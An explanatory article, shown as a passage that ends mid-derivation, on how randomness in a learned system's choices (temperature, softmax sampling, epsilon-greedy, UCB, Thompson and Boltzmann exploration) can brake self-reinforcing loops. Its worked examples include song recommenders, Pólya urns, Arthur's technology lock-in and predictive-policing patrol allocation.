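# Sampling randomness as a brake on self-reinforcing loops in learned systems

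## What is a self-reinforcing loop in a learned system, and where does randomness enter it?

A learned system is a computer program that takes its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Many learned systems help produce the data they learn from. A music service finds out how listeners react only to the songs it plays, and a bank that uses a credit model to decide on loans gets repayment records only from people who received one. This can create a self-reinforcing loop, in which a system's choice produces data that make the same choice more likely next time. An option that gains a small early lead, perhaps by accident, can then be chosen more and more often until the system stops trying anything else.

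A common remedy is to have the system sometimes pick, at random, an option other than the one with the highest score. In the introductory text *Recommender Systems*, Castells and Jannach (2023) warn that software that picks songs, films and products for users can get stuck in its own assumptions, and they list controlled random choice as one way to break the loop. How well this works depends on where in the loop the randomness enters and on how the system learns from the result.

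### Four steps and two songs

One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The system chooses an option.
2. The world responds.
3. The system records the response.
4. The system updates its scores, and chooses again.

Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe the same loop for predictive models. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) is in use. In a loop, this distribution changes with θ, whereas conventional machine learning assumes it stays fixed. A model in a loop can therefore fit its data well partly because its own past predictions shaped that data.

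A system's decisions can create a loop by determining which outcomes are recorded or by changing the outcomes themselves. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. A hiring algorithm learns about the skills of only the candidates the firm hired, so its decisions determine which records it can learn from. A lender that charges an applicant more interest because they were scored as risky makes default more likely, and a default then confirms the score.

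Feedback can either reinforce a model's predictions or undermine them. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models. If the first predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. The second predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and staff may respond by arranging follow-up care that keeps those patients at home, which makes the prediction wrong.

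A loop's effect depends on its strength as well as its direction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI adviser and a group of users, with each side treating the other's opinion as independent evidence. The loop amplifies itself and the group converges on a false belief if the number of users, multiplied by the adviser's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the adviser, is greater than 1. Otherwise, the group finds the truth. With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to exceed this threshold.

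Suppose a recommender chooses between two songs. A listener finishes song A on half of its plays and song B on 80% of its plays, so B is the better choice, but the system starts without that information. It keeps a tally of finished plays, and after three trial plays of each song, A leads 2 to 1 by chance. One version of the system always plays the song with the higher tally. The other version samples, playing each song with a probability equal to its share of the tally.

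| Round | Always the leader | Tally A:B | Chance of B when sampling | Sampled song | Tally A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, finished | 3:1 | 1/3 | A, finished | 3:1 |
| 2 | A, skipped | 3:1 | 1/4 | B, finished | 3:2 |
| 3 | A, finished | 4:1 | 2/5 | A, skipped | 3:2 |
| 4 | A, skipped | 4:1 | 2/5 | B, finished | 3:3 |
| 5 | A, finished | 5:1 | 1/2 | B, finished | 3:4 |
| 6 | A, skipped | 5:1 | 4/7 | B, skipped | 3:4 |

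Under the leader rule, B can never return, because its tally grows only when it is played and A's tally never shrinks. Sampling returned to B, but this was only one possible run. With the responses to A shown on the left, sampling would miss B in all six rounds one time in five. A would then lead 5 to 1, and B would have a 1 in 6 chance of being played next. So sampling from the tally also reinforces whatever is ahead, a process that mathematicians study with urn models.

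### Policy, exploration and lock-in

A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next option. The policy is usually a probability distribution, where π(a) is the probability of picking option a. While A leads, the leader rule is the policy π(A) = 1, π(B) = 0. The sampling rule is π(a) = n(a) / (n(A) + n(B)), where n(a) is the tally of song a.

Exploration means choosing options that do not currently look best, to learn about them. If L is the option with the highest score, the system explores with probability 1 − π(L). This probability is zero under the leader rule and one third in the first sampled round. A bank explores when it lends to a few applicants it would normally refuse because of their model scores, or when it charges the ordinary rate to some applicants the model classifies as risky. It can then check the model's scores against their repayments.

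Lock-in is a state that the loop maintains and the system rarely or never leaves, even when a better option exists. In symbols, π(b) stays at or near zero for an option b whose true value is higher than the leader's, because the system's own choices prevent it from collecting the data that would raise π(b). Usage varies on how permanent this must be. Qiu and colleagues apply the word to beliefs in a dominant and persistent position, and in their formal model to irreversible entrenchment. The song recommender under the leader rule meets the stricter standard, while a system that plays B once in a million rounds meets only the looser one.

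A locked-in system can look healthy from outside. Pagan and colleagues observe that feedback loops often drive decision systems to a stable resting point, and engineers generally want stability. But a stable resting point can be a poor one, and the system's own records may contain no evidence that a better one exists.

### Softmax, temperature and entropy

Shares of a tally make sense only for scores that cannot be negative. Language models and many other learned systems use a different conversion, the softmax. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

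π(a) = exp(s(a)/T) / Σ exp(s(b)/T)

Here s(a) is the score of option a, T is the temperature, exp(x) is e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all options b. If three options have scores 2, 1 and 0, then at T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top option has probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. At T = 0.5, dividing by T turns the scores into 4, 2 and 0, and the top option's probability rises to 0.87. At T = 2, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and its probability falls to 0.51.

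| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.02 |

The softmax turns into the leader rule as T approaches zero, and every option becomes equally likely as T grows without limit. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for users of language models, describes text output as more deterministic at low temperature and more random at high temperature. Users can't set the temperature on every model. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists the setting as no longer supported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

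The amount of randomness can change even when the temperature T is fixed. With two options, the softmax probabilities depend on the gap between the scores, divided by T. At T = 1, a gap of 1 leaves the weaker option a probability of 0.27, and a gap of 10 leaves it about 1 chance in 22,000. A loop that keeps widening the gap therefore reduces the randomness that was slowing it. The amount of randomness also depends on how scores are converted to probabilities. At a tally of 5 to 1, sampling by shares plays song B with probability 0.17, while a softmax over the same tally at T = 1 plays it with probability 0.02.

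The last column of the table gives the entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero only when one option is certain. For n options, it reaches its maximum, log n, when all are equally likely. For three options, that is 1.10 with the natural logarithms used in the table. Shannon also showed that any change that brings the probabilities closer together raises entropy, which is why entropy rises with temperature.

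Entropy measures only how evenly a policy spreads its choices. A policy that divides its choices evenly among bad options has high entropy, so Taricco (2026) warns in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* against treating more entropy as better in general. The same review covers the entropy bonus, a term that designers add to a training objective to reward the policy for staying spread out. With the bonus, the system maximises reward + αH, where H is entropy, instead of reward alone.

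Many researchers also call the weight α "temperature", because for a single choice with known rewards, the policy that maximises this sum is exactly a softmax of the rewards with T = α. In practice, α shapes the policy during training, whereas T can change the probabilities that a finished model samples from. Below, "temperature" always means T.

### Three places where chance enters

Choice randomness is chance in the system's choice of option, such as the draw that selected B in round 2. Engineers can raise it, lower it or switch it off, and it is the only source of chance in the loop that they put there to act as a brake.

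Noisy feedback comes from the world. The listener finishes B four times in five and skips it otherwise, for reasons the system doesn't record. This noise started the loop in the example, since A's lead after three plays of each song was pure luck. If the system's scores can fall, a run of unlucky responses can also reduce a leader's advantage.

Estimation noise is the error that comes from learning from a finite number of samples. B's true rate is 0.8, and an estimate of it is typically off by 0.18 after 5 plays and by 0.018 after 500. More data reduces this noise but doesn't make the listener any more predictable.

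Estimation noise can reduce variety when a system learns to imitate a batch of its own outputs. An option with a probability of 1 in 100 is missing from a batch of 100 independent draws about 37 percent of the time. If the system then matches its policy to the batch, the option's probability drops to zero and the system can't draw it again. The loss of variety that accumulates over many such rounds is called drift, and it occurs even without a preference for any option. Choice randomness can keep a rare option in play, but it also contributes to drift when the system learns from too few samples, because random draws make the batch uneven.

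### What counts as a brake

Randomness can brake a loop in three senses, and it can do so in one sense but not the others. The two-song system, under the leader rule with A ahead, shows how they differ.

Randomness can slow the loop without changing its outcome. Suppose the system plays a random song every other round but throws away the responses from those rounds. A's lead grows half as fast, but B still never gains a point.

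Randomness can also change where the loop ends. Suppose the system plays songs at random for the first 100 rounds, records the results, and from then on plays whichever song has the most finished plays. By round 100, B has very probably overtaken A, with around 41 finished plays against 27, so the system locks in on the better song. It will keep playing B even if the listener later tires of it, because a tally of finished plays never falls.

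Finally, randomness can give a system that has settled on the wrong option a realistic chance of leaving it. An occasional random play may not be enough. Suppose the system picks a song at random in one round out of 100 and plays the leader in the rest, with A at 500 points and B at 1. B is played about once in 200 rounds and gains 0.004 points a round on average, while A gains about 0.5. The gap keeps growing despite the random plays, so A stays in the lead.

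If the system instead scores each song by the fraction of its plays that the listener finished, A's score is near one half. B's score is 1 in 3 after the trial plays, and two more finished plays would raise it to 3 in 5. B typically takes the lead within several hundred rounds. Both systems explore at the same rate, but only the one that scores by fractions can use the results to escape the loop.

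## When does chance cause lock-in, and when does it undo it?

The song recommender that samples from its tally closely resembles a Pólya urn, a model that George Pólya devised partly to study how infections spread. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. On each turn, a player draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After a second red, the probability rises to 3/4.

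### Early luck in the Pólya urn

A run of reds makes further reds more likely, yet the urn has no overall tendency to fill up with one colour. Starting from one ball of each colour, two draws produce two reds with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, two blacks with probability 1/3, and one of each with probability 1/3. More generally, after n draws, every count of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the share of red balls settles on a fixed value in each run, but that this value differs between runs. With this start, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so one colour ends up with more than 75% of the balls in half of all runs and more than 90% in a fifth of them.

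The first few draws matter most. The first draw moves the red share from 0.5 to 0.67 or 0.33, while a single draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than 0.001. If 7 of the first 10 balls are red, the final share typically lands within about 0.14 of 0.7. If 70 of the first 100 are red, it typically lands within 0.05 of 0.7, and if 700 of the first 1,000 are red, within 0.015.

Chance causes all of the imbalance here, and reinforcement preserves it. If a fraction x of the balls is red, the red share after the next draw is still x on average. If the player skipped the draw and added x of a red ball and 1 − x of a black one, an urn that started even would stay even.

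Pemantle notes that economists often call this random limit "lock-in". It is milder than lock-in as defined above, because neither colour is better and the minority colour is still drawn in proportion to its share.

### When the leader gets more than its share

Many loops give the leader more than its current share of the next choices. The urn function f(x) describes this: it is the probability that the next ball is red when a fraction x of the balls is red. In the plain urn, f(x) = x. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews what happens with other functions. In an urn of n balls, one draw changes the red share on average by

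(f(x) − x) / (n + 1)

so the share tends to rise where f(x) is above x and to fall where it is below. A resting point is a share at which f(x) = x. It is stable if the share tends to return after a small push, which happens when the slope of f at that point is less than 1.

Pemantle collects the general convergence theorems. If f is continuous, the share settles on a resting point with probability 1. It has a positive chance of settling on a stable one, and it never settles on an unstable one as long as the draws there remain random. Which stable point a run reaches depends on early luck. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) reports the same result.

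Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. The urn function is then

f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

and a colour with 60% of the balls gets 69% of the draws. The even split is still a resting point, but the slope there is 2, so it is unstable. The only stable points are 0 and 1, and one colour ends up with nearly everything.

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the exact condition for such a monopoly. Let F(k) be the weight of a colour that has k balls. If all colours follow the same rule, one of them takes all but finitely many draws when the sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + … is finite, and otherwise none does. To see why, we can give each colour its own random clock, with an average wait of 1/F(k) before it goes from k balls to k + 1. The order in which the clocks ring reproduces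 the urn's draws. If the sum is finite, a colour gains infinitely many balls in a finite time, and once the first colour does so, the others gain no more. For weights k^β, a monopoly forms when β is above 1. At β = 1 the shares are random, and below 1 they become equal.

The winner is random, but a small early lead makes a colour much more likely to win. With squared weights and a start of 104 balls against 96, the leader has about an 84% chance of winning, according to an approximation that Gottfried and Großkinsky quote for large urns. The losing colour can still keep gaining balls for a long time. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (Gottfried and Großkinsky, 2024) implies that with squared weights, the probability of a loser collecting more than k balls falls only in proportion to 1/k.

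### Arthur's markets

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) used this kind of reasoning to explain how a market can settle on one technology. He starts with a model simpler than an urn. If the rivals are steam and petrol cars, half of the buyers naturally prefer steam and half prefer petrol, and they arrive in random order. Each sale makes the technology sold more valuable to later buyers, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

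Suppose each buyer values their preferred technology 10 units more than the other, and each past sale of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. While neither technology leads by more than 10 sales, every buyer follows their own taste, so the lead changes like the gap between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Once the lead reaches 11, even buyers who prefer the other technology choose the leader, and the lead can only grow. From an even start, reaching that point takes 121 sales on average.

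In this market, chance causes lock-in, because the random order in which buyers arrive carries the lead to one barrier or the other. If the two kinds of buyer strictly took turns, the lead would never exceed 1 and both technologies would survive. If instead each sale made a technology less attractive, say because it used up scarce materials, buyers would turn to whichever technology was behind, and the market would split evenly.

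Arthur (1989) concludes in the later journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, that the result is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily change it. In the example, a subsidy for the losing technology has to make up for the leader's advantage, which grows with every sale, so a subsidy that would have worked early on is soon too small.

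The historical evidence is less exact than the mathematics. Arthur's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which became standard after its inventor arranged the letters to stop the typing bars from jamming, and petrol cars, which gained a lead over steam in the late 1890s. But Arthur also says that in the most common real case, which fits none of the models, people adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, too much depends on it to switch easily.

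### A small amount of random choice

We now add a brake to the plain urn. With probability e (not the constant 2.718), the player ignores the urn's contents and picks a colour by a fair coin toss. Otherwise the player draws as before. The calculations below are worked examples that rely on the general theorems above.

The urn function becomes

f(x) = e/2 + (1 − e)x

and for any e above 0 its only resting point is x = 1/2. Even one coin toss in a thousand draws is enough to replace a limit that differs from run to run with an even split in every run.

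But it can take an extremely long time to get there. Let d = x − 1/2 be the deviation from an even split. Then f(x) − x = −e·d, so each draw reduces the deviation by a fraction e/(n + 1) on average. Over many draws, these reductions multiply to

d ∝ n^(−e)

which agrees with Franchini's general formula for urn functions that are straight lines. To reduce an early deviation tenfold, the number of balls has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/e). At e = 0.1, this factor is ten billion. An urn that is 70% red at 100 balls would still be about 58% red at a million, and it would need a trillion to come down to 52%.

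Pemantle gives an example of the same effect. If the player adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and just 1 of the other, the urn still eventually approaches an even split. But by the calculation above, the number of balls would have to grow by a factor of about 10^500 for the early deviation to shrink tenfold. An engineer watching this urn for any practical length of time would call it locked in, although mathematically it is not.

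### How much randomness is enough?

With stronger reinforcement, a little randomness no longer changes the kind of outcome. Apply the same brake to the urn with squared weights:

f(x) = e/2 + (1 − e) · x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

To find the resting points, write u = 2x − 1, which is red's share minus black's. The fraction on the right then equals 1/2 + u/(1 + u²), and the condition f(x) = x becomes

(1 − e) · u / (1 + u²) = u/2

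One solution is u = 0, the even split. The others satisfy u² = 1 − 2e, so

x = 1/2 ± (1/2)√(1 − 2e)

These two points are stable whenever they exist. They move towards the even split as e rises and merge with it at e = 0.5. At that value and above, the even split is the only resting point.

| Probability of a random pick (e) | Plain urn: growth needed to cut an early deviation tenfold | Squared weights: leader's final share |
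|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^100 times | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 0.947 |
| 0.3 | about 2,200 times | 0.816 |
| 0.4 | about 320 times | 0.724 |
| 0.5 | about 100 times | 0.5 |

At e = 0.1, the losing colour ends up with 5.3% of the balls. Coin tosses alone would supply 5%, so almost every draw it gets comes from a coin toss. The coin tosses leave the loop as strong as before and only set a minimum for the losing colour's share.

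The threshold depends on how steep the urn function is at the even split. If its slope there is s without the brake, random picks reduce it to (1 − e)s. The even split is therefore stable when (1 − e)s is below 1, or

e > 1 − 1/s

Squared weights have s = 2, which gives the threshold of 0.5. Franchini describes a market in which each customer asks three earlier customers what they bought and usually follows the majority. In that market s = 1.5, so the even split becomes stable once more than a third of customers choose by coin toss. The plain urn has s = 1, so any amount of randomness changes its limit.

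Even past the threshold, an early deviation can shrink slowly. With squared weights and e = 0.6, it shrinks only as n^(−0.2), so a tenfold reduction takes 100,000 times as many balls.

The brake also doesn't have to be random. Franchini analyses two people whose wealth grows partly through equal wages and partly through investment gains, which favour whoever is richer. If wages make up a fraction r of all new wealth and gains depend on wealth raised to the power q, equality is stable when q(1 − r) is below 1. This is the same threshold as for the coin tosses, with r in place of e and q in place of s, even though the wages aren't random. The loop weakens because part of the growth doesn't depend on who is ahead. A recommender could achieve the same effect by alternating between its two songs for a fixed part of the time.

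Temperature has a threshold too. Suppose a system chooses between two options with a softmax over their shares x and 1 − x. The probability of the first option is then

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/T))

Its slope at the even split is 1/(2T), so the even split is stable only for T above 1/2. Franchini gives the same result in terms of b = 1/T, with the even split stable only for b below 2. At T = 0.4 the leader settles at a share of about 0.86, and at T = 0.25 at about 0.98.

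This threshold applies only if the scores are shares, which always lie between 0 and 1. If the system applies the softmax to raw tallies, an option with k points has weight F(k) = exp(k/T). The sum of 1/F(k) is finite at every temperature, so by Gottfried and Grosskinsky's condition one option always takes over. A higher T only delays the takeover, because the gap between the tallies keeps widening and eventually becomes large relative to any fixed T.

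### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use urns to study software that tells police where to patrol. In their basic model, one officer covers two districts, and each ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime. Every day the officer visits a district picked at random in proportion to its recorded crimes, so the system already uses choice randomness. If the officer discovers a crime there, the district gains a ball.

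If both districts have the same crime rate, the model is a slowed-down Pólya urn, and the final split of patrols depends on chance and the starting records. If the rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually receives practically all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, even with rates of 10% and 11%.

Whether the runaway is a fault depends on what the system is for. It would be desirable in the song recommender, because listeners finish song B more often and sampling from the tally eventually gives B nearly every play. It is a fault in patrol allocation, where Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each district's share of crime. For rates of 10% and 11%, that means a split of about 48 to 52.

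The proof describes what happens in the distant future. When the rates are this similar, the safer district's share shrinks only as n^(−1/11), where n is the number of records, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 billion times as many records. The practical danger is greater when the rates are further apart or the starting records are lopsided.

To test a more realistic case, Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with police records and estimated drug use from Oakland, California. They compared the district with the most recorded incidents (609) first with the runner-up (379) and then with a randomly chosen district (7). Based on estimated drug use, the district with the most records should get 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. In both, the urn moved towards sending all patrols there.

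More randomness would only partly solve this. Suppose a coin toss decides the officer's destination on 10% of days, and the two districts' crime rates are 10% and 11%. The complete runaway disappears, but the urn settles with about 70% of its records from the district with slightly more crime, instead of the correct 52%, because the officer still finds more crime wherever they spend more time.

### Correcting the records

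Ensign and colleagues propose a solution that changes what the system learns from the patrols but not the patrols themselves. If the officer goes to one district 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other district. In the urn, the player draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

Let x be the first district's share of the balls, and let the crime rates be λ₁ and λ₂. The probability of adding a ball for each district is then:

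- first district: x · λ₁ · (1 − x)
- second district: (1 − x) · λ₂ · x

Both rates contain the same factor x(1 − x), so the urn gains balls in the ratio λ₁ to λ₂, however uneven the patrols are. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urns approached the right shares.

A system can also keep every record and weight each one by 1 divided by the probability of the visit that produced it. A crime found in a district that the officer visits 10% of the time then counts ten times. Statisticians have long used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for surveys in which some people are more likely to be selected than others. Weighting also speeds up the return, because the average early deviation now shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A tenfold reduction therefore takes only about ten times as much data.

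Reweighting needs randomness, because the system has no records to reweight from a district it never visits. If it visits a district very rarely, each record from there gets a huge weight and the estimates become noisy. Reweighting also requires the probability of each visit, which is easy to obtain when a program makes the random choice.

Ensign and colleagues then tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program used by the Los Angeles police and others. The correction filters the program's input without changing the program. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the correction, PredPol's predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right shares. With it, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around those shares.

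Police also learn about crime from the public, whose calls in this model don't depend on where the officer is. These reports weaken the loop but don't remove its bias. If reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest Oakland district 59.9% of patrols instead of 56.7%, and 65.9% instead of 61.0%. To remove the remaining error, Ensign and colleagues filter only the officer's discoveries and adjust the weight of reports from the district the officer didn't visit.

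All of this assumes that residents report crime, and officers discover it, at rates that match the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say their solution might then fail. If the residents of one district rarely call the police, reweighting the patrol data can't recover the missing reports, because it corrects only for where officers looked.

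Whether a system can lock in depends on how much randomness it has relative to the threshold. But even when the randomness is well past the threshold, the effects of early luck may take longer to fade than anyone will run the system. And if the system's records reflect its own choices, it can settle into the wrong state however long it runs.

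## How much exploration keeps a learner from settling on the wrong option?

The urns and tallies described so far count successes, so an option gains by being chosen often. Scoring each option by its average result removes that advantage. But the system can still settle on the wrong option if early bad luck gives the better one a low average and the system never tries it again.

### Bandits and regret

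Researchers study this problem with a model called the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward. Each option has a fixed average reward, which the learner doesn't know at the start.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, measure a learner's performance by its regret, the reward it can expect to lose by not playing the best option every time. Over T rounds, this is

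R = Σ Δ(i) · E[N(i)]

where Δ(i) is the gap between the best option's average reward and option i's, and E[N(i)] is the number of times the learner can expect to play option i.

If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, the learner keeps losing the same average amount per round. It may have locked in on a bad option or never reduced its exploration. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that if a learner does well on every bandit problem, its regret must grow at least as fast as log T. Log T only doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, so a good learner never stops exploring but explores less and less often.

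### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy learner always plays the option with the highest average so far. Suppose two options succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner starts with one trial of each. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. In that case, the better option's average is 0 and the worse one's always stays above 0 because of its first success, so the learner never tries the better option again. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) cites this kind of start as the classic failure of greedy learning.

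The full risk is higher because there is also a 20% chance that both trials fail. The learner then picks at random until one option succeeds and stays with that option forever. The worse option succeeds first in 45% of these cases, so the total risk of lock-in is at least 29%. With a gap of 0.1, the learner therefore loses an average of at least 0.029 successes per round.

In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) prove that a greedy learner always ends up playing a single option when each reward is either a success or a failure. If each option were played forever on its own, its running average would have a lowest point. Ties aside, the greedy learner settles on the option whose lowest point is highest. An early run of failures can therefore rule out the better option, however well it would have done later.

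### Random tries

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy, in which the learner picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest average so far. At ε = 0.1, each of the two options gets 5% of all rounds from random picks. After the unlucky start above, the better option needs more successes than failures to raise its average above one half, which takes ten random tries on average, or about 200 rounds.

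So the learner finds the better option, but long afterwards it still picks the worse one in 5% of rounds. This loses 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 successes per round, or 5,000 in a million rounds.

A designer can avoid this permanent loss by lowering ε over time, but lowering it too fast can make the learner abandon an option for good. If the probability of trying a neglected option falls as 1/t, where t is the round number, the expected number of future tries is infinite and the learner never abandons the option. If it falls as 1/t², the expected number is finite, and the learner may never try the option again.

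Even a probability of 1/t can shrink too fast in practice, because it gives a neglected option only about seven tries between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that an older method, which guarantees every option a probability of at least 1/t, still has regret that grows almost in proportion to T on some bandits.

### Exploring what is uncertain

Epsilon-greedy explores options it has tried thousands of times as often as options it has tried once. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) instead directs exploration towards options with few results. It plays the option with the highest value of

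average + √(γ ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the learner has played the option and γ sets the size of the bonus. With γ = 1, a learner with the unlucky start returns to the better option by round 11, even if the worse one has succeeded every time until then. A neglected option's bonus keeps growing, so in an ordinary bandit UCB never abandons an option for good. Its regret grows as log T, and it uses no randomness except to break ties.

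The amount of randomness in Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, depends on how much the learner knows. For each option, the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible success rates. It draws one rate from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw.

Suppose the learner initially treats all success rates as equally likely. After the better option fails once, the learner gives it a 25% chance of having a success rate above one half. If the learner has also found that the worse option succeeds half the time, it will try the better option in about a quarter of rounds until new results change the distribution. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and its choices become less random.

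### A temperature that falls too fast

Boltzmann exploration picks each option with a probability given by a softmax over the options' average rewards so far. With two options and a temperature of 0.1, an option whose average is 0.1 worse gets 27% of the plays, which reduces the expected reward by 0.027 per round. The designer therefore has to lower the temperature over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that even if the learner knew the true averages, the temperature would have to fall roughly as fast as Δ/ln t to keep regret near its minimum, where Δ is the gap between the two averages and t is the round number.

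But a learner that doesn't know the averages can lock in if it cools this fast from the start. In their counterexample, one option always pays 1/2. The better option pays 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the temperature in round t is 1/(4 ln t), and the better option has paid 0 on every try so far. The softmax then gives it a probability of

1 / (1 + t²)

From round 11 on, these probabilities add up to less than 0.1, so a learner still in this position after ten rounds has a more than 90% chance of never trying the better option again. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to T whenever the temperature stays below 1/(2 ln t) from the first round. A temperature of Δ/ln t is below that limit whenever the gap Δ is smaller than one half.

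One solution is to hold the temperature at 1 for an initial period and lower it afterwards. But the right length depends on the gap and the total number of rounds, which designers rarely know. For two options with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 120,000 rounds of nearly random choice.

The problem is that using the same temperature for every option means treating an average from one trial as just as reliable as an average from 1,000. One way to sample from a softmax is to add random noise from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by the temperature, to each option's score and pick the highest total. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use this method but replace the shared temperature with C/√n, where C is a constant and n is the number of times that option has been played. An option played once therefore gets ten times as much noise as an option played 100 times.

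The repaired rule, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, can be used without knowing the gap or T, and its regret grows at most as (log T)². *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) describes a different repair, which keeps the same temperature for all options but adds increasingly long phases of pure exploration.

| Rule | Random choices? | Favours options with few results? | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
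| Greedy | Only in ties | No | T |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant ε | Yes | No | T |
| Epsilon-greedy, falling ε | Yes | No | log T if well tuned |
| UCB | Only in ties | Yes | log T |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | Yes | log T |
| Boltzmann, cooled too fast | Yes | No | T |
| Boltzmann–Gumbel | Yes | Yes | at most (log T)² |

### When greedy learning works

A greedy learner can succeed if results from one option also reveal something about the others. Suppose it has two options and knows their success rates add up to 1.1. If it keeps playing the worse one, it learns that that option's rate is 0.5, so the other's must be 0.6, and it switches.

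Slivkins and colleagues turn this into a general condition based on what they call a decoy. A decoy is another set of rates that the learner can't rule out, in which a worse option keeps its true rate but becomes the best one. In the ordinary two-option bandit, rates of 0.3 and 0.5 are a decoy for rates of 0.6 and 0.5, because the second option gives the same results in both cases.

For problems with finitely many possible sets of rates, they prove that a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each option can settle permanently on the wrong one if a decoy exists. If there is no decoy, its regret grows only as log T, but almost any sensible learner would also succeed in that case. Decoys are common, and greedy learning fails on almost all bandits in which rewards depend linearly on an option's features, although the probability of failure can be very small.

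A learner is less likely to settle on the wrong option if it sees information about each user before it chooses. It then tends to choose different options for different users, so it collects varied data without deliberate exploration. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) calls this passive exploration and warns that it may fail when conditions change over time. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) studies it partly for fairness reasons, since deliberate exploration can give current users worse service to benefit later ones.

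A designer can also make a greedy learner slower to give up on an option. Zhou and colleagues do this by adding imaginary successes to each option's record. In the simplest version, an option with S real successes in n plays gets the score (S + m)/n, where m is the number of imaginary ones. For two options, they estimate the probability of lock-in on the worse one as

½ · exp(−2mΔ/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the better option's reward, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The learner also takes longer to drop the worse option, which costs about m successes. The table applies these estimates to success rates of 0.6 and 0.5.

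| Rule | Risk of permanent lock-in | Successes lost in 10,000 rounds | Successes lost in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | at least 29% | at least 290 | at least 29,000 |
| Greedy, m = 4 | 1.8% | about 22 | about 1,800 |
| Greedy, m = 8 | 0.06% | about 9 | about 72 |
| Greedy, m = 12 | 0.002% | about 12 | about 14 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0 | at least 50 | at least 5,000 |

The best m depends on how long the learner will run. Any fixed m leaves a small risk of lock-in, so over an unlimited run the learner would eventually do worse than UCB. In simulations of limited runs, Zhou and colleagues found that well-chosen values of m matched or beat leading methods, including Thompson sampling. A learner with a known end date can lose less by accepting a tiny risk of permanent lock-in than by continuing to explore.

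### What an entropy bonus does

Many reinforcement learning systems don't keep an average for each option. They adjust the policy directly, often with an entropy bonus. As noted earlier, the best policy for known rewards r(a) is then a softmax of those rewards with T = α. This follows because the policy maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to each π(a) must be the same:

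r(a) − α log π(a) − α = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/α)

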